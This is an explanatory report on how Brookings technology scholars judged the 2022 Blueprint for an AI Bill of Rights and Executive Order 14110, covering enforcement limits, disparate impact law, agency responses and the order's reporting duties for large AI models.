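# How Brookings technology scholars assessed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Executive Order 14110

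## The two White House documents and the Brookings scholars who assessed them

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022) and Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) were the Biden administration's two main policy documents on artificial intelligence. The Blueprint is a white paper on the protections people should have when an automated system helps decide whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. The order, about 110 pages long, directed federal agencies to act on AI and set deadlines. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Scholars at the Brookings Institution, a Washington, D.C., research organization, reviewed both documents as they came out and kept writing about what followed. Many belonged to its Center for Technology Innovation (CTI). The scholars mostly welcomed the documents' aims on discrimination but worried about who would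 enforce them.

### What the documents contain

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and has no power to regulate, wrote the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The White House announced it on October 4, presenting five protections for everyone in America. Each protection addresses a kind of harm, and some of the examples below come from OSTP's blog post of the same day.

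1. Safe and effective systems. A system should work, and it should not put people in danger. OSTP pointed to software for patient care that had proved unsafe, ineffective or biased.
2. Algorithmic discrimination protections. Systems should treat people equitably. One harm is a hiring tool that learns what a company's current employees look like and then repeats the company's past discrimination.
3. Data privacy. People should have built-in protection from abusive data practices and a say in how others use data about them. OSTP's example was social media data collection that tracks people pervasively, often without their knowledge.
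4. Notice and explanation. People should know that a system is in use and understand how it contributed to the result. A lender that rejects an applicant on an algorithm's output, and cannot say why, fails this test.
5. Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. People should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a person who can fix a problem. Imagine a program that wrongly cuts a family off from a benefit, with no official able to overrule it.

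Sorelle Friedler, then an assistant director at OSTP, explained the Blueprint's scope at *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a Brookings event on December 5. She said OSTP defined the covered systems by their effect on people because the underlying technology changes too fast. The Blueprint therefore applies to any automated system that could meaningfully affect someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. This can include an old-fashioned scoring formula and may exclude a very advanced model that makes no important decisions about people. A technical companion gives steps for applying each principle. For discrimination, these include checking a system for demographic disparities and trying to reduce them.

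The executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was much broader than the Blueprint. It set eight priorities: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, equity and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and civil liberties, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Its passage on equity names the Blueprint as a step to build on. The order also addressed dangers that the Blueprint had mostly left out, such as AI models that could help people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks.

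### What each kind of document can do

Much of the Brookings debate about enforcement comes down to a fairly dry legal question: whom can a given document compel?

OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a non-binding White House white paper. According to its legal disclaimer, it "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and does not change the interpretation of any existing statute or regulation. A company broke no law merely by ignoring all five principles, though the same conduct might have violated an existing civil rights statute.

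An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Agencies have to follow it, within the law, but it cannot give them powers that Congress has not granted. In *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* (2023), a Brookings collection of short reactions, Mark MacCarthy of CTI wrote that, outside national security, the order gave agencies no new authority to regulate AI. The order used an older statute, the Defense Production Act, to impose reporting duties on developers of the most powerful models, and MacCarthy's colleague John Villasenor objected to that use of the statute.

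Another gap is that the order's definition of "agency" leaves out regulators that Congress has made partly independent of the president, such as the Federal Trade Commission. The order therefore uses softer wording for them. Courtney Radsch, another contributor to the collection, noted that it merely "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission to use its rulemaking power. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned in the same collection that the next president could overturn the order "with the stroke of a pen".

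The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, can issue memos that bind federal agencies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Statement on Vice President Harris' Announcement on the OMB Policy* called OMB's March 2024 rules on government AI "a binding memorandum". Such a memo can stop a department from using an untested system and can affect companies that sell software to the government, but it cannot tell a private bank how to score borrowers. Revoking the order that called for a memo does not automatically revoke the memo. Two days after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the law firm Wiley Rein, in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), treated what would happen to OMB's AI memos as an open question. OMB can, however, replace its own memos without asking Congress.

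Only a statute reliably outlasts a change of president, because repealing one takes an act of Congress, so many of the Brookings pieces end by calling for legislation. CTI's own article on the December event, *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, concluded that legislation "might be the only way to make these rights stick". Even a statute needs an agency willing to enforce it, though. The credit laws remained in force, but in *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), another Brookings collection, Aaron Klein and Jude Poirier wrote that the administration had dismantled the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and they doubted its ability to oversee AI in lending.

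### Disparate impact

The arguments about equity also depend on the legal idea of disparate impact, which is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effects on a protected group, without proof that anyone intended it.

Suppose an employer puts 200 applicants through a screening program, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The program has no information about which group anyone belongs to, and nobody at the company wants to exclude either. It passes 90 people from group A and 67 from group B. Dividing B's pass rate by A's gives

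67% ÷ 90% ≈ 74%.

Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that sets the threshold at 80%. Group B would have needed 72 passes to reach it, so the program looks discriminatory. Raghavan and Kim use the same two rates in *Limitations of Four-Fifths Rule* to illustrate the test, which computer scientists often apply when they try to make models comply with discrimination law.

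The ratio is evidence but does not settle a case. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), agencies "generally" treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact, but a smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant. An employer can defend a requirement by showing that the job calls for it. The classic case is the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which concerned, among other things, an employer's demand for a high school diploma. By the National Law Review's figures, 12% of Black men and 34% of white men had one, a ratio of about 35%.

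This matters for software because a hiring model has no motives for a court to examine, and the people who built it may have meant no harm. A rule that required proof of intent would miss many of the cases that worried the Brookings scholars. OSTP's web page for the *AI Bill of Rights* accordingly defines algorithmic discrimination to include both unjustified different treatment and unjustified "impacts". In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) published guidance on how Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on job discrimination, applies to automated hiring tools. The legal duty comes from that statute, since the Blueprint added no legal duties.

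### From the first inventory to the replacement policies

Both documents had precedents. Nicol Turner Lee, CTI's director, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that Executive Order 14110 belonged to a sequence of government actions. Her testimony, *How the White House Executive Order on AI ensures an effective governance regime* (2024), traced that sequence from the Blueprint onward. The table begins earlier, with an order from Trump's first term, and ends with the policies that replaced Biden's.

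| Date | Event | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Trump signs Executive Order 13960, which makes civilian agencies list their unclassified uses of AI (the AI use case inventory) | Agencies |
| October 4, 2022 | OSTP publishes the Blueprint | Nobody |
| January 2023 | The National Institute of Standards and Technology releases its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide | Nobody |
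| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make safety commitments to the White House; eight more join in September | Nobody, by law |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Agencies other than independent regulators; some AI developers, through the Defense Production Act |
| March 2024 | OMB issues M-24-10, its rules for agencies' use of AI (the Biden AI memo) | Agencies |
| October 2024 | OMB issues M-24-18, on how agencies buy AI | Agencies |
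| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Agencies |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump orders senior officials to write an AI action plan | Agencies |
| April 2025 | OMB replaces M-24-10 with M-25-21 (the Trump AI memo) | Agencies |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Nobody, by itself |

The Blueprint had more influence than its low legal standing would suggest. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, argue that it "fed directly into" the Biden AI memo, and they trace the Trump memo back to it as well.

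### The authors

The Center for Technology Innovation (CTI) is one of several research centers in Brookings' Governance Studies program. It publishes a technology blog called TechTank, according to Brookings' *About the Center for Technology Innovation*. Neither CTI nor Brookings took a position on the two documents. Brookings notes with its commentary that each piece represents only its authors' views, and the authors disagreed.

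Turner Lee directed the center throughout and wrote mainly about civil rights and algorithmic bias. Alex Engler, a CTI fellow at the time, published a detailed early assessment of the Blueprint, *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections*, in November 2022. Four other scholars in this report are on Brookings' current list of CTI experts. Darrell West is a senior fellow and was the center's founding director. Cameron Kerry, a visiting fellow, works on privacy and international cooperation. MacCarthy and Villasenor are nonresident senior fellows, whose main jobs are elsewhere. MacCarthy teaches at Georgetown University and earlier held senior posts at Visa and a software trade association. Villasenor is a professor of electrical engineering and public policy at UCLA.

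Wheeler's affiliation is slightly less clear. His Brookings profile lists him as a visiting fellow in Governance Studies and names no center, but a copy of a Brookings listing has him under CTI, and the center's page includes his work. He ran the trade associations of the cable and wireless industries before he became a regulator.

Much of the commentary comes from three collections, two about the order (2023 and 2024) and one about Trump's AI Action Plan (2025). Brookings drew the contributors from across the institution, not only from CTI. Klein, who wrote for all three, belongs to the Economic Studies program, and Mark Muro, who wrote in 2023 and 2025, belongs to the Metropolitan Policy Program. Friedler, who first contributed in 2024, is a computer scientist at Haverford College and a nonresident senior fellow in Governance Studies. Her Brookings profile doesn't list a center.

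Friedler co-authored the Blueprint, contributed to the policy on federal use of AI, and represented OSTP at the December 2022 event. After leaving government, she became a senior policy fellow at Data & Society, a research institute. In November 2023 Brookings published *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability*, which she wrote with Janet Haven and Brian Chen of that institute. She therefore assesses the OMB rules with inside knowledge, but she is also partly judging her own work. She was still willing to be critical, and in *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered on its promises?* (2024) she openly asked whether agencies would comply.

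Engler sat on the panel that discussed Friedler's presentation in December 2022, two weeks after publishing his essay, which faulted the White House for coordinating agencies poorly. He had joined OSTP by the time the order came out, as MacCarthy mentioned in the 2023 collection, so his published criticism covers the Blueprint but not the order.

A disclosure on Turner Lee's testimony lists Google, Meta and Microsoft as "general, unrestricted donors" to Brookings, meaning they did not tie their gifts to particular projects. All three had signed the July 2023 commitments and had an obvious stake in federal AI policy. The disclosure also states that no donation influenced the findings. Outsiders cannot verify that, but several of the scholars wanted tougher treatment of the industry than the order provided. MacCarthy called the order's new requirements for AI companies "pretty slim pickings",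 and Radsch complained that it left the advantages of the biggest technology firms untouched.

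## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: praise for its principles, doubts about enforcement

Engler assessed the Blueprint soon after its release on October 4, 2022. Brookings dates its copy of his article November 21, but the legal affairs site Lawfare published it first, apparently within days of the release. Hendrix (2022) was already discussing the article with him on October 11, in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. That interview, for the website Tech Policy Press, also included Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked on the Blueprint at OSTP until August. Engler was therefore judging the Blueprint's prospects, with very few results to go on. CTI was much less patient in its article, which came after the December 5 event.

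### Engler's answer to the "toothless" charge

Engler liked the five principles but didn't find them original, since nearly every statement of AI ethics contains some version of them. It mattered more to him that the White House had issued them and had documented the harms so thoroughly. His 2020 Brookings article, *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, had faulted the Trump administration's guidance on regulating AI for neglecting those harms, and he thought the Blueprint corrected this.

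Engler thought the criticism that the Blueprint was toothless was misdirected, because OSTP had no power to enforce it. Enforcement was up to the federal agencies, so the Blueprint's value would depend on what they did. Venkatasubramanian agreed. He told Hendrix that OSTP staff could not even talk to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission without lawyers present, and that if OSTP had held out for a law, the document might never have appeared. Engler did concede that it was "probably a communications error" to call a non-binding advisory document a bill of rights.

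Engler's article credits agencies with six main efforts:

- The Federal Trade Commission had proposed rules on commercial surveillance. It had also ordered companies to delete algorithms after they broke the law in handling data.
- The EEOC had published technical guidance on AI hiring software and people with disabilities.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had taken the position that lenders must give a simple explanation when they deny credit, even if an AI system made the decision.
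- The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was reviewing racial bias in health care. It planned to publish principles for algorithms and might change Medicare policy.
- The Department of Education expected to report on AI in educational technology in early 2023.
- The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was leading work by several agencies on unfair property valuations.

Engler called this "a really significant amount of progress", but the items varied a lot in strength. The credit bureau was interpreting a statute that lenders already had to obey. The surveillance rules were only a proposal, and much of the health and education work was still to come.

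He also noted that nobody in government seemed to be examining the algorithms that set the price of college for many students. The Blueprint opposes continuous surveillance at work, yet the Labor Department's only project on the subject concerned the monitoring of workers trying to form unions. At the December event he named insurance as another gap. He worried most about law enforcement, where he saw almost no regulation of federal agencies' extensive use of AI.

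Some agencies also lacked the powers that Engler's argument assumed. He told Hendrix that the Federal Trade Commission can demand data from payment companies such as Venmo and check it for discrimination. The EEOC cannot do the same, and it can act only against employers. If a hiring program from a vendor such as HireVue discriminates, the EEOC has to pursue the companies that use it, one at a time. As a partial workaround, Venkatasubramanian pointed out that a Labor Department office can set hiring guidelines for any company with federal contracts, though these don't cover other employers.

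### Property appraisal and the case against a single AI law

Engler defended the sectoral approach, in which each agency regulates AI in its own field. His main example was the Action Plan to Advance Property Appraisal and Valuation Equity (PAVE), which came out of a HUD-led effort.

Unfair appraisals reduce the wealth of Black and Latino families. Part of the cause is that automated valuation models, programs that estimate what a home is worth, make larger errors in predominantly Black neighborhoods. PAVE called for regulating these programs. Human appraisers get valuations wrong too, so the plan also covered how people enter the profession and get licensed. A general AI law could have dealt with the software but would not have covered the appraisers. Engler said that every serious algorithmic harm he had studied involved a similar mix of software and human causes.

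HUD acted after groups such as the National Fair Housing Alliance pressed it to, and he also expected better policy from an agency that chose its own problem than from one following orders. He added that an agency that starts with one problem can hire a few data scientists, learn from the work and move on to the next problem.

Harlan Yu, who ran the civil rights and technology group Upturn, gave the Brookings audience another housing example. A tenant loses a job during the pandemic, falls behind on rent and faces an eviction filing. The tenant pays, but a data broker sells the record to landlords, whose screening tools keep rejecting the tenant. Yu's remedy, which few people drafting an AI law would think of, was for courts to seal eviction records at filing so that brokers never get them.

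The obvious alternative was the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which set fairly uniform rules for systems as different as elevators and mortgage approvals. Engler argued that because an algorithm is a process by which a computer makes a decision, a law for all algorithms has to work for almost any decision. Such a law could also make regulators responsible for a whole sector before they had the staff to oversee it. Venkatasubramanian objected to defining AI, because a company can call logistic regression, an old and simple statistical method, AI when it wants to sell a product and something else when a regulator asks. He predicted that the EU would struggle with the definition. Engler told the December audience that the Act was certain to pass, though he described the drafting problem as "nearly unsolvable". The EU passed the Act, with a definition of AI, in 2024.

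Engler acknowledged a drawback of the American approach. If an agency wants to act, the policy is probably better, but "if the agency doesn't want to do it, you get nothing." He wanted the White House to reduce the differences between agencies by sharing knowledge among them and pressing the slow ones to act. The Blueprint listed no next steps for the White House itself. The administration had a task force for AI research and an advisory committee for AI commerce, but he saw no equivalent for regulation.

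### Two reporting duties that agencies neglected

Engler's doubts about coordination rested on two instructions left over from the Trump administration.

The first was the AI use case inventory. The council of federal chief information officers, which wrote the guidance for it, required departments to give only their own name, the system's name and a description. Almost every department gave nothing more. Readers could learn that a program existed, but usually not where its data came from, what it predicted, whether people could opt out, or whether a contractor had built it. Engler cited an estimate that contractors build a third of the government's AI systems.

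The second was a memo to agencies about AI in the private sector. As OMB director, Vought (2020) addressed *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* to independent regulators as well as ordinary departments. He signed it on November 17, 2020, though Engler's article dates it to December. The memo was generally deregulatory in tone and told agencies to avoid steps that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". Engler valued it for requiring agencies to report which statutes gave them authority over AI. Their plans were due by May 17, 2021, four months into Biden's term, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition to a New Administration*.

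Seven departments, including Justice, Labor and Education, did not respond. The Environmental Protection Agency reported no relevant authority, although it had regulated air quality models since 1978. The Energy Department replied that it had no information. Only HHS gave a meaningful answer, citing 12 statutes and describing uses it was watching, such as software that detects illness. HUD was among the departments that never replied, even though it had led the work Engler used as his best example of good regulation. That fits his account fairly well, since the same department could do careful work on a problem it cared about and still ignore a request from the White House.

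Engler cited the pandemic and the understaffed agencies that Biden inherited as mitigating factors. Also, only "implementing agencies" had to file a plan, and the council responsible had apparently not decided which agencies those were when the National Law Review described the memo. Engler was reluctant to call the episode a failure when he spoke to Hendrix, but Venkatasubramanian, who had worked in the White House, was willing to because the agencies had missed their schedule. He partly blamed the questions, since basic questions get basic answers. That explains the thin inventory well, but it explains the response to the memo less well, because HHS received the same request as the other agencies and answered it in detail.

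### The doubts in CTI's article

CTI's article welcomed the Blueprint as an encouraging first step but criticized the expectation that companies would follow it voluntarily, which it said "may be too ambitious for companies that generally profit from AI's opacity". The article considered self-regulation insufficient because there was no enforcement regime or central governing body.

Friedler had given OSTP's side at the Brookings event. She wanted protections in place before anyone had to go to court, and she argued that much of the Blueprint was ordinary software engineering, because companies already test their products and monitor them after release. OSTP wanted them to add the Blueprint's disparity checks and human fallback. Some companies had been telling OSTP about their practices since October, and she thought trustworthy AI could become a competitive advantage. This is plausible for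 testing in general, because a company loses money when its product doesn't work. Companies have less incentive to look for disparities, since the results could help someone sue them.

The article's complaint about a missing central body is in some tension with its support for a sectoral approach. People who had worked on the policy continued to resist a central regulator. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), one of whom had been a senior OSTP official, argued for relying on existing institutions instead.

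Another doubt concerned civil rights statutes on housing, credit and hiring, which predate the internet. CTI's writers accepted that these laws should apply online, but worried about systems that infer a person's race or sex without asking for it. Turner Lee had pressed the same point as moderator of the event, asking whether people could take an algorithm to court when they cannot see how it treated them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the EEOC were already applying old statutes to new software, so whether the laws apply may be a smaller problem than whether rejected applicants can find out that they have grounds to complain.

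The article says at least a dozen agencies have issued "some sort of binding guidance" for the industries they oversee, which seems too generous. Its two examples, the Federal Trade Commission's business guidelines on AI and the Food and Drug Administration's principles for good machine learning practice in medical devices, appear to be advice, not binding rules. The dozen is better read as a count of agencies that had published guidance of any kind.

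The article passes on three recommendations from the panel:

1. Apply the principles sector by sector, with solutions suited to fields such as health care, housing and education.
2. Bring law enforcement under the Blueprint, possibly through an addendum, and review how police agencies buy AI.
3. Re-examine existing civil rights law. The article proposes a new White House commission for this.

In a Senate statement, *Making AI more explainable to protect the public from individual and community harms* (2023), Turner Lee asked Congress for a commission with a similar task.

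CTI scholars also wanted Congress to pass data privacy rules and set clear guidance for auditing automated decisions in credit, housing, hiring, education and health care. Friedler noted that members had already introduced many bills on parts of the problem, as TechTarget reported in *Stakeholders want more than AI Bill of Rights guidance*. Engler told the audience he wouldn't count on any of the current AI bills but was hoping for data privacy legislation. He was right to be cautious, since Turner Lee was still describing the lack of a national privacy standard in her 2023 statement.

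### The law enforcement exemption

CTI's article called the treatment of law enforcement "perhaps, the greatest limitation" of the Blueprint. The Blueprint's legal disclaimer, on page two, says the principles do not "prohibit or limit any lawful activity of a government agency", and names law enforcement, national security and intelligence. It adds that giving people notice may be inappropriate where police need to protect sources and methods.

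The Blueprint is non-binding, so strictly speaking an exemption from it changes nothing. Engler described its principles as "especially nonbinding to law enforcement". The Blueprint is also inconsistent about law enforcement, since its fifth principle lists criminal justice among the sensitive areas where systems need extra human oversight.

Jerome Greco, a public defender who supervised digital forensics at the Legal Aid Society in New York, explained at the Brookings event why the omission mattered. Police run a picture through facial recognition software, and it returns his client's face. They put the client's photograph in an array with photographs of people who look similar, and a witness picks the client out. Prosecutors then rely on the witness and never introduce the software's match as evidence. Greco can challenge the witness's identification, but he gets no hearing on the software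 and cannot cross-examine anyone about it. A right to notice and explanation would help his client a great deal, but the disclaimer limits that right in police work. Even a binding rule for federal agencies would not have applied to many of his cases, because most of the officers a New York public defender encounters are local.

Greco suspected that police agencies would have resisted the principles anyway, and that OSTP may have decided that covering them wasn't worth the backlash, but he still thought an explicit exemption emboldened them. Yu was "extremely troubled" by the disclaimer but saw it as a political concession made to get the document published, and he considered the document a major step forward on balance. Friedler did not address the exemption in her replies, and Turner Lee moved on to privacy without asking her about it. Venkatasubramanian came closer to an answer in October,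 when he told Hendrix that the dangers of police AI were well known, that there was very little governance of it, and that the area was "still work in progress".

### Whether departments followed the Blueprint

Engler had argued that the Blueprint's value depended on what federal agencies did. A year later, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) of Virginia Commonwealth University searched the public records of the 15 federal departments for mentions of the Blueprint and for work in line with its principles, in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*.

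Five departments had mentioned the Blueprint by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done something after October 2022 that matched at least one of its principles, but the researchers could not tie that work to the Blueprint. Departments had often started earlier, as HHS did when it issued a guide to trustworthy AI in September 2021. Other actions had a better explanation. Treasury, for example, appointed a responsible AI official in December 2022 as part of its plan for complying with Trump's Executive Order 13960. The researchers also suspected that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had influenced departments more than OSTP had. They concluded that the Blueprint's effect on departments was "limited to non-existent".

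This evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Lage and colleagues interviewed nobody, and they acknowledge that officials can use a white paper without citing it. Their numbers are also slightly inconsistent. They found matching work at 12 of 15 departments, but a footnote names only two departments without it. They found no sign that HUD had focused on algorithmic bias before the Blueprint, although PAVE had called for regulating valuation software. Because they studied departments, they did not systematically review the Federal Trade Commission, the EEOC or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which make up half of Engler's list.

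The study undercuts part of the case for the Blueprint. At the December event, Friedler had cited new work at Labor and HHS, which TechTarget reported as responses to the guidance. The study makes such a connection hard to prove. It weakens Engler's argument less, because he had never claimed that the Blueprint caused the agency actions he praised, and PAVE predated it. His view that agencies would do the substantive work held up reasonably well. But the researchers found little sign that a non-binding document had made reluctant departments do more. Their review covered roughly the first year, so it could not capture the Blueprint's later influence on the Biden AI memo.

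## Executive Order 14110: civil rights promises and the limits of presidential power

Executive Order 14110 gave federal departments assignments with deadlines, which the Blueprint had not done. Brookings collected its scholars' first reactions just after the signing in October 2023, and Turner Lee defended the order before a House subcommittee in March 2024. Just before that year's presidential election, Brookings (2024) asked several of the same scholars about the order's first year. Nearly all of the scholars thought the order was an improvement, but they disagreed about how much a president could achieve without Congress and whether this president had stretched one old statute too far.

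### What the order told agencies to do about discrimination

The White House told agencies to apply existing laws rather than creating a new kind of discrimination claim, and it gave the Justice Department the most work. The attorney general had to help other agencies enforce civil rights law where AI was involved, and the head of the department's Civil Rights Division had 90 days to call a meeting of the government's civil rights offices. Within a year, the attorney general also had to give the president a report on AI in criminal justice, covering bail, sentencing, police surveillance and crime prediction, with recommended safeguards and limits on use. The Blueprint's disclaimer had mostly excluded police work, so this requirement partly met what Greco and Yu had wanted in 2022, although the report would not bind police departments.

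Four other departments had assignments of their own:

- HHS had 180 days to publish a plan for the automated systems that states and localities use to run its benefit programs. The plan had to address notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials, and appeals to a human reviewer.
- The Agriculture Department had the same deadline for guidance on its own benefit programs, including when an applicant can appeal to a person.
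- The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring with AI.
- HUD had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening and on digital advertising for housing and credit.

HUD's guidance had to cover the use of eviction records, the problem Yu had described at the Brookings event. But guidance only explains what the law already requires, so a landlord could go on buying the same records until HUD or a tenant brought a case. The order was weaker still on mortgages. Because the regulators were independent, it only encouraged two of them to consider making the companies they regulate check their lending models for bias.

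### Turner Lee's questions about redress

Turner Lee gave the White House "a round of applause" for its nondiscrimination provisions, then asked how anyone could identify a civil rights violation in an opaque AI system, who would decide whether it deserved punishment, and what the injured person could do about it. She thought Congress would have to guide the agencies on all three questions, and she found it unclear how or when the Justice Department would act.

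A meeting of civil rights offices doesn't solve the problems facing a patient whom a hospital's software ranks too low for extra care. The patient never sees the ranking, and the doctors may not know what produced it. If an official suspects bias, someone still has to decide how large a disparity breaks the law, and a settlement between the agency and the hospital may not help the patient.

Turner Lee sounded more satisfied at the House hearing. When Representative Ayanna Pressley asked whether the order's steps were sufficient to address bias in AI, Turner Lee answered, "I wholeheartedly agree." That answer probably overstates her confidence, because she was the Democrats' witness at a hearing that Republicans had called to criticize the order, and she immediately asked Congress for guardrails on facial recognition and a data privacy law. After a year of agency work, she wrote in the Brookings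 anniversary collection that the order "still lacks the necessary enforcement" and that questions remained, as they had in 2023, about how officials would identify, monitor and rectify violations.

### A disparate impact statute for AI

The civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains gave the fullest answer to her questions in *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*, which Brookings published on September 13, 2024. He wanted Congress to pass a new disparate impact law that would cover any AI affecting people's rights and opportunities and would not require proof of intent.

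Bains illustrated such a case with a warehouse that hires only people who can lift 50 pounds. A rejected woman must first show that the rule excludes many more women than men. The employer must then show that the rule serves a legitimate need, for instance because employees move heavy boxes all day. She can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need, for example if most packages weigh under 25 pounds or machines can lift them. With software, the plaintiff can show the disparity from the system's overall results, without knowing how it reached them.

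Existing law allows disparate impact claims in employment, housing and lending, but Bains argued that it leaves large gaps elsewhere, including much of health care and criminal justice. A separate statute covers institutions that take federal money, such as hospitals and police departments, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that only the government can bring disparate impact cases under it. Government enforcement tends to rise under Democratic presidents and fall under Republican ones. Bains therefore called for a statute that covers all these fields, a right for individuals to sue, and more money for the enforcement agencies. Ideally, the statute would also require companies to test a system for disparities and look for fairer alternatives before using it.

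This deals with Turner Lee's questions fairly well. Statistics would identify the violation, the injured person could sue, and a court would decide. The weak point is access to the statistics, because a rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection, while the landlord or software vendor has everyone else's records. Mandatory testing would help only if outsiders could get the results, and Bains acknowledged that Congress would need to add transparency rules. He replied to the objection that this approach would cost too much and slow innovation by saying that lenders are already subject to disparate impact law and that testing is a small part of their costs.

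The proposal's political prospects were weaker than its merits. In 2022, a House committee had approved a privacy bill with a similar provision by 53 to 2. In June 2024, the drafters of its successor removed the provision just before a committee session, civil rights groups objected, and the committee canceled the session. Bains hoped for a law in early 2025. In April 2025, Trump instead announced that his administration would eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, and the Justice Department repealed its regulations on the subject without taking public comment, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026). This set back Bains's proposal but supported his argument that people need to be able to sue for themselves.

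### Why a significance test would not be enough

In the 2023 collection, the sociologist Rashawn Ray proposed that AI tools meet the .05 significance level common in academic journals before anyone uses them in policing, courts, health care or hiring. He took this to mean 95% confidence that the results are valid.

Significance at the .05 level means that if a tool had no predictive ability, chance would produce a result at least as strong as the observed one no more than 5% of the time. Passing the test is evidence that the tool does better than chance, but it may be only slightly better.

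Take a program that predicts whether applicants will succeed in a job, where half of them do. In a trial on 10,000 people it gets 5,100 right. Guessing would average 5,000, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50.

The program's accuracy is two standard deviations above guessing. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 4.6% of the time. The program passes Ray's test but gives the wrong result for 49% of applicants.

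The test is even less useful for judging fairness. Bains cited a 2017 study of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, which were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong up to 34% of the time for darker-skinned women. Even the worst of these programs could pass separate tests on both groups, because 66 correct answers out of 100 is significantly better than chance. A tool can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Bains's other example was software from the health company Optum that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how sick they were. Black patients had generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated their needs. Its cost predictions could have been highly statistically significant even as it directed too little help to Black patients.

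Ray listed equity as a second requirement alongside significance, and wanted tools to work similarly for everyone, whatever their background. Equity is the more useful requirement, but it needs its own measurements: error rates for each group, a limit on how far they may differ, and a check that the software predicts what its users care about.

### How much the order could require

MacCarthy approved of the order's basic design. Like Engler, he preferred specialized agencies to a single AI regulator, because the risks depend on how people use a model. But he objected that, outside national security, the order had many agencies write voluntary standards and best practices. The Commerce Department, for example, had to develop standards for watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated. Government agencies would have to follow these standards, but private companies could ignore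 them.

West saw the same limit on disinformation. Watermarks on official content can help people recognize a genuine government message but do nothing about fakes from a campaign or a foreign government, and he expected a "tsunami" of those in the 2024 elections. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents got calls in which a cloned voice of Biden told them not to vote, a case that came up at the House hearing. A watermark on the real president's statements would not have stopped the calls. West wanted Congress to require campaigns to disclose AI-generated content.

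Wheeler likewise wrote that beyond a few measures "the president's mandatory authority runs dry", and he had warned that a successor could cancel the whole order. But he praised the administration for going as far and as fast as its authority allowed. MacCarthy was more critical, because a president who lacks a power can still ask for it. He called it "a missed opportunity" that the order did not say what new authority the administration needed, apart from a law on children's privacy. He suggested starting with Engler's proposal to give existing agencies new powers. His criticism seems the stronger one, since a list of requests would have taken the White House little effort and no new authority, although nothing suggests that Congress would have acted on it.

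A year later MacCarthy was dissatisfied with national security policy too. The administration had just issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, which barely touched on weapons that select and kill targets without human control. It referred to a declaration, signed by almost 60 countries, that commits governments to "appropriately oversee" such systems. MacCarthy wanted the United States to help negotiate a binding treaty. Kerry was more positive about the package because he focused on the accompanying framework, which prohibited some uses outright. For example, agencies could not use AI to suppress free speech or to discriminate solely on the basis of a protected category.

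### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2 imposed the order's one substantial duty on private companies. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

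Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the duty applied above these thresholds:

| What the company had | Reporting threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data center | A theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast internal connections |

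An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A cluster at the threshold, running at full capacity, would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a general model that had to be reported. Real training takes longer because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

Wheeler called this the order's most consequential part because it was one of the few that were binding on companies. MacCarthy noted that an official had threatened to take companies to court if necessary. The economist Anton Korinek, who had joined a call to regulate the most advanced AI, wrote that the order would help him "sleep a little better tonight".

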